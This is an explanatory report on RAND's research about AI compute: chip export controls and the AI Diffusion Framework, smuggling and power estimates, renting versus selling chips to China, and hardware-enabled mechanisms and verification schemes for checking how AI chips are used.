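# RAND's research on AI compute: export controls, hardware-enabled mechanisms and data-center security

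## Who studies AI compute at RAND, and why do they focus on chips?

RAND is a US nonprofit research organization that studies public policy, much of it for the military and other parts of the federal government. Since 2023, its researchers have published on AI compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. This power comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. The reports cover who should get the most advanced chips, how to check what the owners do with them, and how data centers should protect the chips and the AI models they hold. Lennart Heim, a computer engineer by training, led the compute research until he left RAND in December 2025.

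An AI chip is a data-center processor built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers train a large model by running thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. This training produces the model weights, a set of learned numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Chips can't be copied that way, so keeping them from certain buyers is mostly a matter of trade law. Protecting weights from theft requires security engineering. RAND has worked on both problems.

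US export controls require a government license to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In October 2022, BIS created two control categories, 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers containing them, and required a license to send either to China. The rule covered chips that passed thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. BIS measures processing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800.

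Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the rule. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, added a test of performance relative to chip area, and extended the license requirement to more countries. The rules have kept changing since. Most recently, in November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted sales to third-party data centers in arms-embargoed countries and required licenses for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

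### The case for governing AI through chips

Heim argued for using chips as a policy lever half a year before he joined RAND, in a podcast interview from Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. He compared the inputs to an AI project: compute, algorithms and data. Algorithms and data are stored on hard drives and are easy to copy, so a government that wants to withhold them has to stop every leak. Chips are physical objects that several groups cannot use at once. They are also excludable, meaning that governments can deny them to one buyer while another gets them.

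Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. They sit near large supplies of power and water, and Heim pointed out that no AI company runs its service from a basement. He guessed in 2023 that fewer than 100 organizations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time, which would be few enough for a regulator to track.

The next premise is that officials can count chips and the hours customers use them. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over a network, promise not to look at what their customers do. Netflix rents from Amazon, a direct competitor in video, because encryption keeps its work private. But Amazon still knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for 60 days has bought 1.44 million chip-hours. If the chips are A100s, that allows at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>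 operations, which limits the size of any model trained in that time. Heim claimed only that the count "gets you a long way"; it does not show what the operations were for.

Finally, few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells the lithography machines for the finest circuits. The United States and a few allies can therefore set terms for much of the market. Wiblin asked Heim what would stop a developer from moving abroad to escape American rules. Heim answered that export controls could keep the chips from going to countries that would not enforce such rules.

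Based on these premises, Heim proposed a registry of everyone holding more than 5,000 chips, which would be voluntary at first and perhaps enforced later by cloud companies. He also preferred that customers rent chips rather than own them, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time and a government has little control over a chip that has left the country. None of this existed then. Chips were sold openly and nobody tracked them, so the premises described what chips make possible but left open whether governments and companies would cooperate to do it.

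The main objection to focusing on chips is that better algorithms reduce the number needed for the same capability, which makes controls on them less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement falls to a third every year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. A project to train it would fall below a registry's 5,000-chip threshold within a year. Wiblin thought a home computer might eventually be enough, and that controls on compute might work for only a decade or two.

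Efficiency helps the largest owners too. In the same illustration, an owner who still has 10,000 chips after five years can do as much with them as 2.4 million chips could do today. Heim and his co-authors made both points in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. According to the summary on GovAI's *Lennart Heim* page, falling costs let more groups reproduce existing capabilities while helping big investors in compute stay ahead.

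How serious the objection is depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a fixed level of capability is enough to do great harm, the biggest developers' lead offers little protection, because everyone can eventually reach that threshold. If defenders with stronger models can contain weaker ones, a lasting lead is valuable. Heim leaned toward the second view in the interview but didn't commit to it. He called stopping access forever "a really high burden" and said that controlling compute "buys us a couple of more years." He expected even that much because the compute in use had been doubling every six months, faster than the trends that lower the threshold.

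He was no more confident about the hardware. He said policymakers loved hardware solutions, but he had to tell them that "stuff is not secure." That warning applies to hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that would enforce rules on how the chip is used or help check compliance with them.

By the end of 2024, Heim had said in *Forecasting Like a Pro*, a RAND question-and-answer piece, that export controls depend on AI systems continuing to need compute and on AI hardware continuing to improve. Hardware improvement matters because a country cut off from new chips would lose little by using its old stock if the new ones were no better. With steady improvement, the ban leaves it further behind each year.

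### From GovAI to RAND

Heim studied at ETH Zürich and RWTH Aachen and co-founded Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI such as the growth of training compute. He then led compute governance work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to his author biography at Lawfare. Several of his papers with GovAI propose rules for particular actors based on the premises above. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats cloud companies as record keepers and guardians of AI systems, and another paper proposes that the US government require them to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do.

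He worked at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025. He led compute research in the Technology and Security Policy Center, according to his Just Security biography, and taught AI policy at RAND's graduate school. While he was there, his public writing turned toward chip exports and competition with China. Since leaving, he has worked in Washington as an independent researcher on semiconductors and AI policy, and he continues to advise governments and AI companies.

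### RAND's centers, their publications and their funding

Two RAND centers produced most of this work before October 2025. The Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as AI and biotechnology, change competition and threats between countries. The Meselson Center worked on biological threats and emerging technologies. Most of its early projects were about biology, such as screening DNA orders, but its director, Sella Nevo, co-wrote RAND's 2023 report on protecting model weights.

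The two centers merged into the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) on October 1, 2025, according to a RAND newsletter from that month. RAND's *Staff* page names Nevo as its founding director. RAND lists eight research areas for the center, including compute, AI security, energy and biology. CAST is part of RAND Global and Emerging Risks, a division that also includes a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence.

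Up to the merger, the main publications on chips, power and model weights were:

- 2023: *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights*, an interim report on how to protect trained models from theft.
- January 2024: *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, on chip features that might let some controlled chips go abroad without a license.
- May 2024: *Securing AI Model Weights*, the full report, which introduced five Security Levels for protection against increasingly capable attackers.
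- January 2025: *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim's analysis of the rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip access.
- January 2025: *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, on the electricity that AI data centers will need.
- May 2025: *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a commentary in which Heim expected Chinese models to catch up within the year and placed the American advantage in compute.
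- 2025: *Expanding U.S. Net Available Power Capacity by 2030*, which identified 66 barriers to enlarging the grid's capacity.
- September 2025: *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), which rejects the idea of a sprint to artificial general intelligence and proposes a national strategy for spreading AI use.

Government contracts pay for most of RAND's work but apparently not for most of this research. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal 2025. A little over half came from the Army, the Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security and other national security agencies, about 19 percent from foundations and other contributors, and less than 1 percent from private companies. The funders that commissioned work worth $100,000 or more include only one Commerce Department agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and not BIS,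 the agency with the most use for research on chip exports.

Philanthropy provided a good part of the money for the AI centers. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* notes that TASP initiated the work and paid for it from operating income and gifts, and donors also support much of CAST's research. The best-documented donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in April 2023 for a policy training program and a research fund, and another $10.5 million that October, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. TASP received $6 million in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology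 Initiatives (2025)* lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025. The four gifts total $24.5 million. In each case the donor let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money, so the grant records link it to programs and centers but not to the findings of any report.

### The dispute over the 2023 executive order

That funding became a political issue within weeks of President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. Section 4 of the order extended compute-based regulation from exports to activity within the United States. It required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, safety tests and protection of model weights, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. The interim reporting threshold for models was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about sixty times the maximum for the cloud customer in the earlier example.

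In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND researchers had significantly influenced the order's requirements and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. It also described Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND information scientist, as well-known effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has put much money into work on AI risk. Both men had worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND.

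Nevo replied in VentureBeat a few days later that the article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that RAND had advised policymakers for decades. He said that neither he nor the Meselson Center had been directly involved in the order or known of it, and that its provisions on model weights came from voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House months before RAND's report. He acknowledged that the center's work may have indirectly influenced other parts of the order. His account of the weights provisions is persuasive, but he spoke only for his own center, and Alstott directed the other one.

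Ted Cruz, then the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, questioned RAND's role in the order in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024. He cited Politico's account that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, and argued that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson had described a smaller contribution, initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz demanded a detailed account of RAND's role and the names of everyone there who had worked on the order.

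Parts of the letter are weak. Several paragraphs are about alleged censorship on social media, which has little bearing on who drafted the order. The letter calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, which it was not, although Moskovitz had been a major early investor in Anthropic. It also lists Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, although VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023. The overlap with Alstott's testimony is better evidence, and suggests that RAND's advice reached the text, as RAND partly conceded in its own statement. But the overlap cannot show that donors determined the advice. Donors often fund researchers who already share their views, so the published record would look much the same whether or not the funding influenced the advice.

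President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The argument about influence has since moved to the chip rules and to Matheny's time in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University center that depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, and Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. RAND's compute research cannot have shaped the first of those restrictions, because BIS issued them in October 2022, more than a year before Heim joined RAND.

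## What has RAND argued about chip exports, and did US policy follow?

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended chip controls to most of the world. Heim published a guide to it the next day, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In his account, the government wanted to keep the United States and its partners ahead in AI and manage security risks while still letting useful technology spread, aims that seem to compete. It pursued them all through compute, since other countries wanted American-designed chips and the government could attach conditions to buying them.

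### How the AI Diffusion Framework rationed chips

The framework put every country in one of three tiers, which SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by a semiconductor research firm, lists as follows:

- Tier 1: the United States and 18 major allies and partners, with the easiest access to chips.
- Tier 2: all other countries outside Tier 3, with limits on how much they could buy.
- Tier 3: 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, plus Macau.

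BIS would presume that it should deny licenses for exports to Tier 3 countries. It would apply the same presumption to any company headquartered there or with a parent company there, wherever the chips were going, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). For example, a Chinese company could not get around the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

Each Tier 2 country had a default quota of 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the computing power, so the same quota would have covered only about 20,000 B200s.

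Companies could exceed the quota by meeting security standards and becoming "validated end users." According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a company headquartered in Tier 1 could place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI processing capacity in any one country outside the tier. A company headquartered in Tier 2 could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times its country's default quota. These higher limits gave data-center owners a strong reason to accept American security rules. They also favored the biggest companies, such as Microsoft, because the 7 percent limit allowed more chips for companies with more total capacity.

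The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the world's AI should run "on American rails." Heim asked in his subtitle whether export controls can create a US-led AI ecosystem at all. He had already said that controls work only while AI keeps needing compute and hardware keeps improving. Quotas on friendly countries also work only if those countries can't buy comparable chips elsewhere. In 2025 they mostly couldn't, because China was short of advanced chips itself.

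Critics objected to the framework's reach. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it "sweeping" and "interventionist" because it governed where buyers could install chips and how they had to secure them, as well as how many they could import. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Tier 2 grouped Singapore, which buys American F-35 fighter jets, with Yemen. A week after the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes as dramatically lowering the barrier to the spread of AI. The framework's supporters included Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so had a commercial interest in the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the new administration to keep and strengthen the framework, partly to curb smuggling.

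In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and several US allies had protested against the rule. The quotas never took effect, so it is unknown whether they would have tied Tier 2 countries to American technology or driven them away from it.

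The retreat also left companies unsure which older rules still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licenses. At the end of May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that such sales still needed a license because the requirement predated the framework.

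### Does total compute matter more than the best model?

Heim didn't expect export controls to stop China from building good models, so DeepSeek's success was less of a problem for his case than for the government's. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he argued that the gap between the best US and Chinese models was the wrong thing to measure.

Heim compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but not many products or enough for a large market. In the same way, a country short of chips can concentrate them on one training run. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models. The shortage instead limits how many companies can compete at the frontier, how many ideas they can try, and how many users they can serve. Heim also pictured AI systems as virtual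 employees, whose number depends on the chips available to run them. If the United States has ten times the compute, it can put ten times as many to work.

A chart in his commentary shows the United States with 77 percent of compute and China with 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one rather than ten to one. That is still a large lead, and his argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

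Open models pose a harder problem for Heim's expectation that limited compute would hold back China's soft power, because they let China gain influence without supplying the chips that run them. Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. On OpenRouter, a platform that directs requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its users may choose cheap models more often than others do. Heim's RAND colleagues Daniels and Dohmen (2026) later took up the problem in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, which recommends more support for American open models and a "recalibration" of export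 controls.

The same Lawfare article calls the chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek*, had answered an early version of this criticism by arguing that the first real restrictions came in October 2023, when BIS closed the loophole that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800. That answer was much weaker by late 2026, three years after that date. Heim also argued that the government enforced the controls badly. His commentary lists chip designs that got past the 2022 thresholds and Chinese companies that stockpiled memory after learning of new rules from a leak. The examples are real, but the policy can't be tested if every disappointing result is blamed on poor enforcement.

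### How many chips reached China anyway?

The largest failure Heim described was at TSMC, which made about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. He put their combined computing power at that of about 1 million H100 chips. He wrote that this far exceeded even the highest estimates of smuggling, which he placed in the tens of thousands of chips. He relied on others' estimates for that comparison and made none of his own.

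Later work has put the smuggling figure much higher. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research group Heim co-founded, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the total in two ways, using simulations that draw each uncertain number at random many thousands of times.

Epoch's published figure for smuggled chips is a weighted blend of two estimates. The first is based on chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch added up alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled up for undetected smuggling. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving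 about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who avoid such sellers. The supply-chain method gave a median of 530,000 and the market method 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of smuggled chips, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged cases are genuine, a detection rate of 80 percent would mean a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 percent would mean 2 million. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total, and neither has been proved in full.

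Epoch's estimate is close to earlier ones. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. But Epoch based its market method on theirs, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

Heim's main claim still holds even with smuggling on this scale. Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. China had roughly another 1.2 million from legal purchases and its own production. That would give it about 8 percent of the world total, or about 13 percent at the top of Epoch's range. These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

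### Will there be enough power to keep the lead?

The American lead also depends on electricity. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (January 2025), Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Heim extrapolated recent growth in chip supply and estimated how much power the chips would need. They forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need 68 gigawatts by 2027 and 327 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continued. They warned that companies that could not find power in the United States might build abroad, which would weaken the American lead and make theft easier.

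Epoch's figures allow a rough check of the two forecasts, which imply growth of about 70 percent a year. Extrapolating backward at that rate gives demand of about 24 gigawatts in 2025. If all 22 million H100-equivalents were actual H100s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, they would need about 30 gigawatts. The true figure is lower because newer chips do more work per watt. That puts demand near the level implied for 2025, the forecast's first year, although most of the predicted growth was still to come.

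### Should the United States rent chips to China or sell them?

Data centers abroad can serve Chinese customers without chips entering China. Heim had preferred renting chips to selling them since his 2023 interview, because a cloud company can cut off a customer. RAND proposed renting in August 2025, after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls.

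RAND published the response, and CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) reproduces part of it. Heim very probably co-wrote the response. CNAS's *Sharper* (2025) credits three commentaries, including this one, to a group of five people, of whom only Heim worked at RAND.

The commentary argues that chips, once sold, disappear into data centers with unknown users. A cloud provider keeps the chips and can check who its customers are and whether they have links to the Chinese military. American companies also earn money twice, when Nvidia sells the chips to a cloud company and when that company rents them out. Each renewal of a cloud contract gives the United States some leverage, while a chip buyer needs to come back only every three or four years.

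Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), published the same day, argued for selling chips to China. It argued that if the United States deprives China of chips, China will develop its own faster, and American companies will lose both the market and their influence.

In December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200, a much more capable chip than the H20. From January 15, 2026, BIS reviewed license applications for it case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions included testing by an independent laboratory before export and proof that American buyers had enough supply. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-center contractor Introl, also reports a 25 percent tariff and a 50 percent cap on volume. Under the BIS rule text,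 buyers had to screen their remote users, and applicants had to list remote users with ties to China and several other countries. The rule thus allowed sales but included some of the customer checks that the RAND commentary called for from cloud companies.

In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had not sold any H200s in China because Beijing hadn't let companies buy them, Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports. Beijing's refusal weakened the argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on American ones, but it also fits a warning from people who made that argument, that restrictions would push China toward its own chips. According to the same newsletter, China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025.

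Renting, by contrast, had plenty of customers. The end of the AI Diffusion Framework helped leading Chinese AI companies use billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips through the cloud, according to another Lawfare article. This is evidence of demand for renting chips, as RAND proposed, but not of the control the proposal promised. The proposal relied on American cloud companies to check their customers and cut them off when necessary, and foreign data centers may have less reason to do either.

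The November 2026 rule targets this kind of remote access. It requires a license to export AI chips, or transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The rule applies to data centers anywhere, and operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a license.

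In 60 days at full speed, 760 H100s could perform about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twenty-fifth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a model. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for many ordinary uses, but not enough to train a leading model quickly. According to Johnson, preventing such training is a stated purpose of the rule.

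The rule extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which Lutnick considered more likely than most to pass chips on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement. The remote-access control applies when chips move abroad, so it appears to allow renting from data centers inside the United States. This is close to what the RAND commentary proposed, but much narrower in scope.

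Cutting off remote users is possible, but it can also cut off people who are allowed access. In June 2026, the administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's leading models, then withdrew the order less than three weeks later. According to Lawfare, the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, which effectively forced Anthropic to shut the models off for everyone. Although the order covered models rather than rented chips, a cloud company would have the same problem if it couldn't tell its permitted customers from the others.

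### How do other RAND researchers see export controls?

RAND has no single position on how strict the controls should be. A RAND report from February 2026 on AI and uncrewed aircraft warns that overly strict controls could severely weaken American industry, because the United States no longer has a monopoly on the technology. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), the report's main recommendation is a faster process, based on better data, for the agencies that share responsibility for export controls. Heim had also complained that officials acted too slowly, but he wanted them to enforce the controls more firmly.

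In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) asked how long any controls can last. In his economic model, each actor compares the value of a dangerous AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring. This widens the gap between the number of actors who want it and the number the authorities will allow to have it, and the authorities have to police that gap.

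Sytsma found that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. His description of the model suggests that the conditions are a falling cost of the capability, demand above what the authorities will tolerate, and enforcement costs that grow beyond what the authorities can sustain. Export controls counter the first by making the capability more expensive. If the cost falls to a third of its previous level every year, a control that triples it delays an actor by one year, and one that raises it tenfold delays the actor by about two years.

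Sytsma would use that time to build defenses and to control the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with AI, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. This is consistent with Heim's remark in 2023 that controlling compute gains a few years. It gives less support to his later argument, because a lead in total compute doesn't stop a small group from acquiring one dangerous capability.

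### Is there evidence that RAND influenced the rules?

Heim's paper on the AI Diffusion Framework came out the day after the rule, so it explained a decision the government had already made. He may have advised officials earlier, but the paper alone doesn't show that he did. Better evidence of RAND's influence would be a citation in a rule or bill, testimony whose proposals reappear in one, or a researcher who moved from RAND to the office that drafted one.

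Evidence of that kind exists for the 2023 executive order, but the disputed section was mostly not about exports. The known staff moves were also from the White House to RAND, rather than from RAND to the White House. The contacts that Matheny and Alstott brought with them may have made officials more willing to listen to RAND's researchers, but this is weak evidence of whether a particular report changed a rule.

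BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Any influence RAND had on the rule's text would probably have gone through those two offices, and BIS's announcement mentions no outside research.

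Agreement with RAND is much easier to find. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), by authors outside RAND, also argues that export rules should protect the American lead in total compute. The customer checks in the H200 rule resemble those in the RAND commentary, but GovAI had also proposed similar checks for cloud companies. Officials could have taken these arguments from any of the several groups making them, or worked them out themselves.

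The larger decisions of 2025 and 2026 mostly went against Heim's advice. The administration approved sales of the H20 and H200, although he preferred renting, and later restricted much of the renting that had developed abroad. Nvidia's influence is better documented. Lawfare describes months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before Trump loosened the chip controls. Trump at first demanded 20 percent of the H20 revenue. He settled for 15 percent after negotiating with Huang, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026).

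## Could AI chips enforce or prove how they are used?

Export controls give the US government little say over a chip once it is abroad. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which build rules or checks into the chip or the equipment around it, might give the government more control. Apple's iPhones and Google's data centers already use features of this kind for other purposes, as CNAS (2024) pointed out. If such mechanisms worked on AI chips, the government could allow some sales that it now blocks.

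### Licensing chips or limiting their connections

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) is RAND's first detailed study of the idea. It takes up a question from the October 2023 rule in which BIS asked the public for technical solutions that would justify exempting some chips from categories 3A090 and 4A090 (BIS, 2023). RAND published the paper three months later, with a subtitle that repeats the question's heading almost word for word. The paper examines two designs, offline licensing and the fixed set.

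Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid license. The chipmaker or a regulator would issue the license as a small, digitally signed file, and the chip would check the signature and confirm that the license was meant for it. After a set time or number of operations, the license would expire and the owner would need a new one. Someone could carry the file into the data center by hand, so the chip would never have to go online.

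*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a later design that prevents owners from reusing a license. The chip generates a random number and accepts a new license only if it matches that number. The design also repeats the checking circuit many times across the chip, so disabling one copy would achieve little.

For example, a chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations over a 90-day license. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required a report, would need some 32,000 such licenses, and the issuer would probably notice a customer who asked for that many.

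Licensing would make smuggled chips useless once their licenses ran out, but it would not show what a licensed chip was doing or whether its owner had rented it to someone else. A buyer could also spread its license requests among front companies, and would need fewer licenses each year as algorithms improved.

The fixed set limits the size of a computing cluster. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so a chip that can do this quickly with only a few others is much less useful for training. BIS had already sketched a version in its question, in which up to 256 chips would have fast connections to one another but could send or receive no more than one gigabyte a second outside the set. Each chip would prove its identity to the others with a secret key held in tamper-proof hardware.

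At the speed in the earlier example, a set of 256 chips would need about 31 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Joining several sets wouldn't speed up ordinary training much, because data would leave each set too slowly. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and sending that out of a set would take more than two minutes. In ordinary training, chips exchange about that much data every few seconds.

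However, the same set could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under four months, enough to train a smaller but still useful model. It could also run a model that someone else had trained, and many sets could serve many users without exchanging data with each other. The limit is getting weaker for training too, because developers have had growing success in spreading training over many smaller clusters, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

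Simple designs may be more realistic than ambitious ones. Baker and colleagues considered complex mechanisms especially likely to have flaws that would let owners bypass them. Security specialists they interviewed often favored handling security in a separate part of the chip, which would be simpler to protect.

### How could governments check each other's AI projects?

The 2025 paper by Baker, Kulp, Oliver Marks, Miles Brundage and Heim is about verification, which means checking that a party keeps to agreed rules. For example, the United States and China might agree to test powerful new models for their usefulness in building weapons of mass destruction before releasing them widely. Neither would want to hold back a model unless it could confirm the other was doing the same. The authors reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware and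 international relations. They considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

Under this scheme, each country declares its large data centers and what it runs in them, using technology that keeps the details confidential. Inspectors check that the declarations are true and that the declared work follows the rules. They also look for undeclared work, whether in a declared data center or an undeclared one.

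A sensible violator would cheat where the checks were weakest. If inspectors could catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centers, the whole system would catch such a violator only about 20 percent of the time. Better chip security alone would therefore do little against a country that could hide its chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

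| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips produce signed records of the code and data they process | Early versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
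| Analog sensors | Power meters and other instruments show whether chips did more work than declared | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence through informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

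Features inside the chip give the clearest view of its work, since any other method means inferring that work from outside. Some of these features are in limited use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used one to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But chip designers tend to put speed ahead of security, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. The inspecting country may also not trust the company that makes the chip.

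With sensors, inspectors don't have to rely on the chip's own records. If an owner declares a job that should take 60 days but the power readings are consistent with 100 days of work, inspectors can ask about the other 40. They could also repeat random parts of the declared job on chips they trust and compare the results. The difficulty is precision, because with an error of 5 percent, a data center with 100,000 chips could hide work equal to that of 5,000, enough to count as a major project under the researchers' definition. The researchers accept that methods like this work best where a small undeclared share of computing isn't a serious danger.

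The other three layers rely on how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could use a much smaller team of loyal, closely watched people, and automation may reduce the number it needs. Such a team could defeat whistleblower programs and interviews at once, and would leave fewer informants for intelligence agencies. The six layers are therefore less independent than they appear.

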